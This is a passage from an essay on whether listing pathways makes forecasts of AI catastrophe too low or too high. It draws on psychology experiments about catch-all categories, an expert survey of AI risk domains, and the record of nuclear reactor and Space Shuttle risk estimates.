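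Neither experiment compared the answers with records of real breakdowns. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of delays, while mechanics blamed it for 41%, so at least one group was wrong about cars. The students with the pruned tree may have been right to give everything unnamed only 14%, and the others may have overrated starting and ignition faults because the tree displayed them. The experiment shows that the list affects the size of the catch-all, but other evidence is needed to show that the catch-all is too small.

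### Forgetting, misfiling and trust

People might underestimate the catch-all category for at least three reasons. They may not think of the causes removed from the tree (availability). They may think of a removed cause but count it under a remaining branch (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated the three by varying the credibility of the cover story, observing which causes people came up with, and observing how people sorted causes into categories.

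Availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity added to the problem wherever a fault tree's designer could not remove it from the causes or categories. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should contain.

These three explanations have different consequences for someone forecasting from their own list. If credibility had been the cause, the problem would largely disappear, because forecasters know how their own lists came about. Ambiguity moves probability between categories but doesn't change the total. For example, a student whose tree has no battery branch may count a corroded battery terminal as an ignition fault, which might partly explain why the ignition share rose from 14% to 34% on that tree. Only a cause that never comes to mind is left out of the total, so the finding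 that availability matters most favours premise 3.

Psychologists use "availability" for the habit of judging an event likely if examples are easy to recall or imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates's 1962 work on people living on flood plains, who treated the largest recent flood as an upper limit on future losses and had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred. The researchers also compared people's estimates of 41 causes of death in the United States with public health statistics. On average, participants estimated that tornadoes killed 564 people a year and all diseases killed about 89,000. The actual figures were 99 and 1.74 million.

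The breadth of the category does not fully explain that second error. Participants underestimated most of the common causes of death, including specific ones such as strokes, and overestimated most of the rare ones. The causes they overestimated were also dramatic, while those they underestimated tended to kill one person at a time without attracting attention. A catch-all category has no dramatic examples to make it memorable.

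### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, however anyone describes it. In support theory, a judged probability belongs to a description. Each description A has a support s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence that the person can muster for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

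P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Two descriptions of the same event can have different supports. "Homicide" covers the same deaths as "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", but the longer description may bring more cases to mind or make them more prominent. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, state the assumption as a pair of inequalities. If A₁ and A₂ are separate cases that together make up A, then

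s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The left-hand inequality means that naming the cases inside a description never lowers its support. The right-hand one means that judging the cases separately and adding their support gives a total at least as high as judging them together.

These assumptions imply that people will underestimate the catch-all and overestimate the named causes, as they did in the car experiment. Suppose a problem has five possible causes, each with a support of 1, and the list names three of them. The catch-all covers the other two, so with its full support of 2 it would get 2/5, or 40%. If the words "all other" bring to mind only half of that support, the catch-all gets 1/4, or 25%, and each named cause rises from 20% to 25%.

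The theory also predicts that when people judge one possibility at a time, their answers should add up to more than 100% if there are more than two possibilities. Suppose there are four possibilities, each with a support of 1, and each of four people judges a different one against "something else". If "something else" again gets half the support of its contents, it has 1.5, and each person gives their own possibility 1/2.5, or 40%. The four answers add up to 160%. When there are only two possibilities, the alternative to each is a single specific thing, so the answers should add up to 100%.

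Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, propose that people discount the "all other" category more when the evidence for the named possibility is stronger. In their model, the weight on the unnamed alternatives is w = 1 − b·s(A), where s(A) is the strength of the evidence for the named possibility A and b is a positive constant. They asked 115 Stanford students and staff to judge how likely it was that a student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, given one course the student had taken. The student was certain to have one of the four majors, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but only 7 participants gave totals of 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was an unusual choice, such as modern physics. A typical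 course counts as evidence for all four majors, and participants raised the probability of each without lowering the others enough to compensate.

Brenner and Koehler illustrate the likely reason with an election. When asked whether a popular incumbent will win, people think of reasons the incumbent might lose. They don't consider why each challenger might win, as they might if the question were about an outsider. AI forecasters who have spent years on one pathway, such as a misaligned system that seeks power, may be in a similar position. They will have considered many reasons it might not happen, but few of those reasons lead them to another pathway.

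However, support theory poses a problem for the overall argument. It predicts that people neglect the catch-all category and overrate named possibilities for the same reason. When someone judges a single pathway to catastrophe, the unnamed alternative consists mostly of futures without a catastrophe, and discounting those futures makes the pathway look more likely than it is. If the theory is right, evidence for premise 3 may count against premise 4, which says that no other error makes up for the shortfall.

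### Doctors and unnamed diagnoses

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested these predictions on physicians. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in the lower right abdomen, whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also had appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease on their list. The researchers told both groups that the patient had exactly one condition.

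Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Doctors with the long list gave 69% to the same set of possibilities, some of which were now named. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one. So the catch-all got about 72% of the probability it should have had, a higher proportion than the mechanics' 49% or the students' 30% and 37%. Still, leaving diagnoses off the list lowered their combined probability, even though they included appendicitis, which every doctor knows can cause pain in that part of the body.

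A second case concerned a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each of 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University judged the probability of one of four prognoses, knowing that colleagues were judging the others. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Only one of these outcomes could happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194%. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute this result to attention, with a possibility gaining weight when the question spells it out. Forgetfulness can't explain it, since physicians don't need to be reminded that a patient might live for five years.

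To test whether people simply overrate whatever they are asked about, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. They asked half for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If the students had overrated whichever outcome they were asked about, this total would also have exceeded 100%.

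Unlike the car experiment, the heart attack case has real frequencies to compare the estimates with. All four groups of physicians overestimated the frequencies reported in the medical literature. Each group therefore rated the named prognosis too high and the unnamed remainder too low. A forecaster who added up such judgments would overestimate the total, even though the remainder was too small every time.

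The same neglect can affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with lupus, fever and a headache to 148 medical students. For half the students, the description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the others, the same sentence also mentioned four more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended a CAT scan of the head, compared with 32% in the second, although both groups had the same facts about the patient.

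### When naming a case lowers the estimate

Other experiments have found no general tendency for estimates to rise when some of what a description covers is named. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students in Britain and the United States questions about people such as Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely Sarah was to hate "some types of pets". Others judged a phrase with the same meaning that named either a typical case ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets").

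Across all the questions analyzed, the average estimate was 56.2% for the general description, 57.3% when it named a typical case and 44.6% when it named an untypical one. In an earlier study that Hadjichristidis and colleagues also describe, students thought death from "a natural cause" more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Such judgments, in which naming some of a description's contents lowers its estimated probability, are called superadditive.

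Hadjichristidis and colleagues attribute this to people picturing a category through its typical members. On this account, a typical example adds nothing, and an untypical one lowers the average. They also tried reminding people of examples without changing the question. Before answering, some students spent a minute memorising a list of words that included "horses" or "tarantulas". Their average estimates were 55.0% and 55.1%, hardly different from 56.2%. Having an example in memory does not seem to be enough to change an estimate if the question doesn't include it.

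These results contradict the left-hand inequality of support theory, which concerns naming cases within a single description. They are less relevant to the right-hand inequality. The car and hospital experiments depend mainly on that one, because each named cause in them received its own probability. But Hadjichristidis and colleagues also cite Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, who found that separate judgments of two complementary possibilities can add up to less than 100% when people have little evidence for either. That finding weakens the case for the right-hand inequality too, in a situation that resembles many questions about the distant future.

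The wording of a catch-all therefore matters to forecasters. "Other pathways, such as a war started by a faulty translation" might get a lower probability than plain "other pathways", because the example is so specific and unlikely. It is hard to predict whether this would happen with one-off events such as an AI catastrophe. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add up cases when they think in frequencies and average them when they judge how well a case fits a description, which would make such superadditive judgments more likely for one-off events. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of the parts exceeded the whole by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which points the other way.

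### Spreading probability evenly

People can also assign too much probability to a catch-all category. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) shows that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal share for each category. It suggests that people start from equal shares, an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know. Their probabilities therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories, an effect called partition dependence.

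The wording of a question alone can suggest how to divide the possibilities. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of work by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. One wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter than the other days or that it won't, which gives a starting probability of 1/2. Another leads people to compare all seven days, which suggests 1/7.

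Equal shares can make a catch-all too large or too small, depending on how complete the list is. With five named pathways and a catch-all, each category starts at 1/6, or 17%. The bias toward equal shares then pulls the catch-all up if the unlisted pathways account for 5% of the outcome's probability, and down if they account for 40%. A long list gives the catch-all a lower starting point, which makes some sense because a longer list should leave less out. But dividing one catch-all into several, as a partition of AI harms by type does, gives each its own share even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about them.

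The same bias could explain part of the car experiment. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted mix of the support for an event and a prior belief. If the prior gives each category on the tree an equal share, the three removed branches and "all other" together start with 4/7, or 57%, on the full tree. On the pruned tree, "all other" covers the same causes but starts with only 1/4, or 25%. Someone who relied on equal shares alone would therefore put "all other" 32 points too low, and someone who also used evidence would make a smaller error.

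The mechanics were 23 points short, which this model can reproduce if equal shares had a weight of 70%. The students were 33 and 38 points short on the two pruned trees. Even a weight of 100% would not explain the 38-point gap, and the students gave equal shares less weight than that, since they assigned 43% to the battery and 12% to the engine on one pruned tree. They must also have neglected the missing branches for another reason, probably because they forgot them.

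A questionnaire about AI catastrophe can trigger the bias twice. Suppose it lists five pathways, "other" and "no catastrophe". Dividing the probability equally among these seven answers would put the probability of catastrophe at 6/7, or 86%, while a yes-or-no question would start at 50%. An expert would adjust both figures, but if the adjustment is too small, the expert will give a higher probability of catastrophe on the longer questionnaire. The probability assigned to "other" might then be too high, even if it is too small a share of the total probability of catastrophe.

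### Forecasts that reach decades ahead

Researchers could give one panel of AI experts a full list of pathways and another panel a list with some removed, then compare the probabilities they assign to "all other". This would show whether AI experts are inconsistent in the same way as mechanics and doctors, but not which panel was more accurate, because nobody yet knows how likely an AI catastrophe by 2100 is.

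The neglect may be worse for distant outcomes. The doctors already knew about appendicitis, and listing it was enough to restore its probability. Redelmeier and colleagues advise clinicians to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, rather than weigh one specific diagnosis against everything else. A forecaster can do this for pathways that someone has already described, but not for one that depends on an invention of the 2060s, because nobody can list it today.

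On the other hand, experimenters deliberately remove large branches, while people who write their own lists probably leave out less likely pathways. Other mechanics assigned 38% of the probability to the three branches missing from the mechanics' tree. If a forecaster's omissions are less likely than that, the catch-all category needs less probability, and a bias toward equal shares might give it enough or even too much. The evidence for each pathway is also weaker for distant events, and in the experiments by Koehler and colleagues, people neglected the alternatives less when the evidence was weaker. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI experts, since they may find the arguments for particular pathways very strong.

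In the earlier numerical example, the five listed pathways have a probability of 2% each and the eight unlisted ones have a combined probability of 7.7%, which makes the true total 16.6%. If the forecaster's catch-all is too small by the same proportion as in the experiments, it gets between 30% and 72% of what it should, and the forecaster's total is between 11.7% and 14.7%. This assumes that the forecaster has judged the listed pathways correctly, which the physicians in Tel Aviv did not do for their prognoses. If the forecaster instead put each listed pathway at 3%, even the smallest of these catch-alls would give a total of 16.1%, and the largest would give 18.9%, which is too high.

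Experts don't always neglect unnamed possibilities. In one survey, AI researchers gave "other scenarios" a higher median than any named scenario. That could reflect real doubt about the named scenarios, or it could be partly due to how the survey divided the possibilities. Forecasters can check their own habits on questions that resolve within a year or two by recording the probability they give to "other" and counting how often it comes true. If they gave "other" an average of 10% and it came true in 20% of cases, they would have good reason to raise it on similar questions. But someone forecasting to 2100 couldn't tell from that record how many pathways have yet to appear.

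## When spelling out possibilities makes estimates too high

Premise 4 is that no other error inflates an enumeration's estimate enough to offset what the enumeration leaves out. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years measuring how well political experts forecast, found an error that might. Exercises meant to make experts consider more possibilities also led them to assign probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

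### Other endings to the Cuban missile crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 without a war. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked experts on world politics how likely other outcomes had been, with and without breaking those outcomes into more specific ones. "A violent ending", for example, covers anything from a skirmish at sea to a nuclear war. If the specific endings do not overlap and leave nothing out, their probabilities should add up to that of the general description.

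The experts' judgments exceeded that limit. According to Tetlock and Lebow, the more effort experts put into exploring alternative worlds, the greater the risk that they would assign "too much subjective probability to too many scenarios". In a review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities for the alternatives added up to well over 100%.

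Experts who had strong theoretical commitments and liked settled explanations tended to resist this effect and to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock calls such people hedgehogs and calls open-minded, self-critical thinkers foxes. Foxes were the most likely to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. They are also the better forecasters, at both short and long range, so choosing people with good track records would not remove this error and might make it worse.

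A higher probability for war in 1962 is not necessarily a mistake, because people who know how a crisis ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was, and imagining alternatives may correct for this. LeCompte describes exercises in which experts revisited the conditions they had faced when they made a forecast, which partly corrected their memories of what they had predicted. But correcting for hindsight can't justify probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes that add up to more than 100%.

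### Scenarios for Canada and Japan

Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story for each, including the forces that would bring it about. Tetlock tried the technique on his experts with questions about whether Canada would break up and what would happen to the Japanese economy.

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, according to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and on the Canadian question the average expert's total was 158%. The physicians in Tel Aviv had a similar total, 164%, but each of them judged only one prognosis, while each expert judged every outcome. Because the experts' totals were about right at the start, the storytelling must have caused the excess, not merely having several outcomes to judge.

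The effect was larger for experts than for people outside their field, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios where things stay the same. Both conditions apply when an AI specialist writes detailed stories about catastrophe.

The exercise also raised the experts' probabilities for events that then didn't happen, which suggests it made their forecasts less accurate. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, as it must be with only two topics. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise would have appeared to improve the forecasts. But probabilities that add up to more than 100% are wrong whatever happens, because only one of the competing outcomes could come true.

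When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original probabilities, while foxes tended to keep the proportions from the exercise and scale the figures down. Suppose an expert starts with a 25% chance that Canada breaks up and a 75% chance that it survives. After the exercise, the expert gives the various kinds of break-up a total of 78% and survival 80%, which add up to 158%. Going back to the original estimate puts the chance of a break-up at 25%, while scaling down puts it at 78/158, or 49%. Scaling down obeys the rules of probability, but it keeps most of what the stories added.

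A list of risks lacks even the safeguard that probabilities must add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives five pathways to catastrophe 6% each when each should have been 3%, the total is 30%, which does not reveal the error. The 100% limit helps only if the forecaster also estimates the probability of no catastrophe, separately and with equal care.

### Vivid detail, rounding up and double counting

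Tetlock attributes the Canadian result to vividness. The expert starts with an abstraction, "all possible paths to Canada's disintegration", and moves to particulars: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, Alberta flirts with the United States. Each particular makes the story easier to picture, but it also adds a condition that must hold for the story to come true. The expert also finds it harder to keep the remaining possibilities in mind. LeCompte reports that the inflation was worse for more detailed scenarios, and that the ways a scenario could unfold, which are what an enumeration lists, could end up with more probability than the scenario itself.

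Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the chances of rare events, and experts did so more than educated outsiders. This error may be harmless for a single event, but it adds up over a long list. If twenty independent pathways each have a true probability of 0.2%, the chance that at least one occurs is 3.9%. A forecaster who works in whole percentages has to enter either 0% or 1% for each, and probably won't enter 0% for a pathway they thought worth listing. With 1% for all twenty, the chance that at least one occurs rises to 18.2%.

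Double counting inflates the total even if every single figure is right. For two pathways A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If two pathways each have a 10% chance of occurring and a 5% chance of occurring together, the chance of at least one is 15%. Adding their chances gives 20%, and treating them as independent gives 19%. The independence formula subtracts only the 1% chance that both would occur by coincidence. It doesn't account for one event that the forecaster has listed under two names, or for two separate events with a common cause.

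### Eighteen AI risks at 10% or more

All three problems could affect the MIT and University of Queensland survey of 272 experts on AI risk, whose full results appear in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts forecast harm over the five years to September 2030. For each of 24 risk domains, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

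MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, lists as its first finding that 18 of the 24 domains each carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The other six domains are each above 5%, and including them raises the chance to at least 89%.

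Nobody on the panel gave either number. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of a catastrophe in at least one domain, and they warn against reading the 18 results as a high probability that one will occur, because the outcomes are likely correlated. The experts rated only domains they knew, with 34 to 163 people per domain, so few if any judged the whole list. The figures also assume "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In the scenario with pragmatic and cost-effective measures, five domains stay above 10% and all 24 remain at 5% or more, so the same calculation gives at least 78%.

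The definition of "catastrophic" is also broad. A domain qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, a "total surveillance state" or any of several other harms. The financial threshold is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, and a kind of fraud that cost $20 billion a year would meet it if experts added up losses over the whole period. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but for catastrophes on the scale of 800 million deaths. An 85% chance of at least one event in such a broad class is not obviously absurd, but reading it as the chance of mass death would be a serious mistake.

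#### How far correlation lowers the figure

A simple model shows the effect of correlation. Each domain has a danger score that depends partly on a factor common to all domains, such as the speed of AI progress, and partly on its own circumstances. Each score follows a bell curve, and a domain has a catastrophe if its score falls in the top 10% of its curve. The table applies this model to 18 domains, each with exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe.

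| Correlation between any two scores | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of domains affected if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 31% | 5.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 18 |

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of affected domains, which is 18 × 10%, or 1.8, in every row. It only concentrates the catastrophes in fewer futures. So anyone who thinks the chance of at least one catastrophe is low must either think several domains would go wrong together or reject some of the individual estimates. In the actual survey, that chance can't be as low as 10%, because the estimate for "dangerous capabilities" alone is 21.5%.

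The domains also overlap by definition. "Weapons and cyberattacks", at 21.0%, covers people who use AI to cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%, covers abilities such as weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system used to help make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The combined estimate is 42.5% if the two are added and 38.0% if they are independent, but 21.5% if every catastrophe in the first domain also counts in the second.

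Other domains are causes more than outcomes. Competition between AI developers, at 16.6%, is dangerous because it leads them to release unsafe systems, which then cause harm through a cyberattack, an accident or something else on the list. Governance failures work similarly. One attack with a hastily released model could count under competition, governance, security vulnerabilities, weapons and dangerous capabilities, and five groups of experts could each be right to include it. To add up the estimates, a forecaster would first have to assign every catastrophe to a single domain.

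#### Whether the individual figures are too high

The survey's design may have inflated its estimates. Tetlock found that spelling out possibilities raised estimates most among open-minded specialists in the topic, and this survey had specialists rate their own subjects. Saeri and colleagues say that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. In the second and third rounds, participants also read one another's reasons, some of which described specific disasters.

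The five-level scale could also have raised low estimates. Dividing the probability equally among the levels would put 20% on the catastrophic one, so an expert who saw no chance of catastrophe but moved a quarter of the way toward an equal split would answer 5%. One participant wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, since it would have to combine with something like widespread institutional collapse, yet the panel's average for that domain was above 5%. The experts disagreed most about the extreme levels, so a minority may account for much of that average. If one expert in ten says 50% and the rest say zero, the mean is 5%.

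However, Saeri and colleagues find their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since an estimate of 10% would meet it even if the right answer were 1%. A better check would be to ask the same experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe, in any domain, by 2030. An expert who gave 15% after giving 20% to a single domain would have contradicted themselves. If they gave 40% instead, comparing that with their estimates for each domain would show how much overlap they had assumed.

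### When the total comes out too high

Suppose a forecaster has no catch-all. The total is too high if the forecaster has overstated the listed pathways by a larger factor than the omissions require. With l again as the forecaster's figure for those pathways and L as their true probability, the total is too high exactly when

l / L > 1 / completeness.

In the earlier example, where the list covered 9.6 points of a true 16.6%, the forecaster would have to overstate the listed pathways by a factor of 1.73 for the total to be too high. The 1.58-fold inflation in the Canadian exercise would produce an estimate of 15.2%, which is slightly too low. If the list covered 80% of the true probability, the same inflation would make the estimate 26% too high. Tetlock's factor is an average over all outcomes for one country, so it only indicates a plausible size for the error.

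The same overstatement can make an estimate too high over a short horizon and too low over a long one. In the model where new pathways keep opening, the listed pathways had a probability of 4.9% over one decade, and the true total was 5.8%. Overstating the listed pathways by a factor of 1.58 gives 7.7%, which is too high. Over five decades, the listed pathways had a probability of 22% and the true total was 39%, so the same factor gives 35%, which is too low. This would be consistent with the claim that lists fall further behind with time, even though premise 4 fails at short range. But it assumes that the overstatement stays constant. A longer horizon leaves more room for imagined scenarios, and nobody has measured whether that increases the overstatement.

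Adding pathways to correct an underestimate is risky for the same reason. Suppose the forecaster with 9.6% finds ten more pathways, each with a true probability of 0.1%. Together they should add about one percentage point. If the forecaster assigns 1% to each, the total rises to 18.3%, above the true 16.6%, even though the list still omits the pathways that account for most of the missing probability.

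Fixing only one of the errors can also make a forecast worse. The forecaster at 15.2% was close to the truth because the overestimate from vivid stories offset most of the underestimate from missing pathways. If that forecaster learns to discount the stories and returns to 9.6%, the total is further off even though the probability of every listed pathway is more accurate.

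## Fault trees compared with accidents in reactors and spacecraft

The lists have to be compared with outcomes to show whether missing pathways or overrated ones cause the larger error in practice. Engineers can make this comparison for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, because analysts published estimates and the machines then ran long enough for some to fail.

### Calculating the chance of a core melt

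The most serious reactor accidents begin when the fuel in the core overheats and melts. By the mid-1970s this had not happened at any American power reactor of the standard light-water type, so analysts had no base rate and had to calculate the frequency. The first detailed attempt was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactors in the United States. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a government official, directed the study, which took three years and cost $3 million, according to a history by the NRC. In the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer questions whether anyone should dare to try such a calculation "till we really know how".

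Earlier calculations had been much cruder. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes one from 1966, in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. The company reasoned that three subsystems would all have to fail, and that each would do so once in a hundred years. Rasmussen's team worked in more detail:

1. They chose initiating events, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside power.
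2. For each one, they drew an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail.
3. They used fault trees to work out how each safety system could fail, down to individual pumps, valves and operators.
4. They took failure rates for these parts from reactors where they could, and otherwise from other industries or from judgment.
5. They multiplied the probabilities along each sequence and added up the sequences that ended in a core melt, leaving out those they considered negligible.

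The total was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of 5 either way, for a range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000.

In 1977 the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis and six colleagues to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, though they were sure that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Errors such as poor treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several supposedly independent systems, had lowered the figure. The team had also raised it by often using the cautious values that regulators prefer and by ignoring people's ability to improvise in an emergency.

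A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrates both kinds of error. It knocked out several backup systems at once, and a reader of WASH-1400 would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. But the staff saved the reactor, at one point by supplying water with a pump meant for another job. An appendix to WASH-1400 estimated a 1 in 300 chance that such a fire would end in a core melt. For part of that calculation, the team assumed that four relief valves, which failed after five and a half hours, had failed at random times. This gave a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. In fact, the valves failed because they had run out of compressed air after repeated use. Lewis and colleagues note that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

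The reviewers held that no set of trees can include everything, so they judged completeness by the size of the omissions. They called a missing sequence significant if including it would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found one since the study came out, though some members had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, the most sceptical member, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. The industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that WASH-1400 was too optimistic by a factor of less than 4 at most, and was probably too pessimistic.

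### Three Mile Island

The NRC (1979) responded to the review in a statement on 18 January 1979, withdrawing its endorsement of the study's executive summary. As Raju recounts, it also stopped treating the overall risk estimates as reliable. Ten weeks later, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and coolant escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

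Whether WASH-1400 had missed this pathway is debatable. In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett mainly blame the control room's poor diagnostic equipment. WASH-1400 had not considered this when estimating the chance that emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core. But it had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues pointed this out six months before the accident, and complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect it. The analysts had listed the general kind of accident but left out one of the reasons it was likely.

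The accident also did not prove that the predicted rate was too low. If American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt.

### Which accidents and reactors to count

Later accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 added to the record, but analysts disagree about which accidents to count. Raju counts commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted, including one at Saint-Laurent in France where 50 kg melted in 1969. Cochran's 2011 count also includes experimental reactors that had supplied a grid. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) review several counts, including Cochran's, for the NRC in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*.

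| Record | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per | Multiple of WASH-1400's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water reactors (Siu and colleagues) | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 reactor-years | 5 |
| World, Fukushima counted once (Benjamin and colleagues) | 3 | 15,080 | 5,000 | 4 |
| World with smaller meltdowns, Fukushima counted once (Raju) | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 | 8 |
| The same, Fukushima counted as three (Raju) | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 | 10 |
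| World with experimental reactors (Cochran) | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 | 15 |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's (Cochran) | 3 | 1,900 | 630 | 32 |

Every count gives a higher rate than WASH-1400, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and accidents were independent, the chance of at least one accident in the American record, the only record WASH-1400 was meant to predict, would be 17%. The chance of three or more in Benjamin and colleagues' record would be 4%, and the chance of six or more in Raju's would be about 1 in 7,000.

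Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributes its own reactor-years to the total, which makes sense for estimating how many reactors are damaged per year of operation. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence against the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues also note that two of the accidents they count fell within the first 4,000 reactor-years, and conclude that the risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the calculated risk. The upper figure deserves less weight, because any period chosen to end just after an accident will show a high rate.

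Siu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a worldwide average treats all reactors as interchangeable and unchanging, although they differ in design, location and regulation, and operators have modified them after each accident. For 61 American reactors, recent fault-tree estimates of core damage, a slightly broader category than core melt, range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a mean of about 1 in 20,000.

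This matches WASH-1400's figure, but Siu and colleagues call the match largely a coincidence. WASH-1400 gave no numbers for earthquakes or for fires and floods inside the plant, and the recent estimates include them. Plants have also become safer and analysts have revised other parts of their models, so the total did not rise when these pathways were added. For instance, early studies relied on expert judgment for how often initiating events occur, and operating records later showed that those estimates were too high. But a French study in 1990 found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or at low power can be comparable to the risk at full power. Analysts who considered only full power could have missed about half of the total.

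Manufacturers' estimates for new reactors are far lower. Raju cites one of 1 in 10 million per year for a Russian design at Kudankulam in India. Starting with no preference among possible rates and counting six past accidents, he calculates a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate is that low. This rules out such a rate for the reactors in the record, but a new design could be much safer. Raju reports that even exponential improvement in safety over time does not reconcile the manufacturers' estimates with the accident record, though a design with few years of operation has almost no record of its own.

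### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the first loss, asked people at NASA how likely a fatal failure was. Engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, while managers went as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

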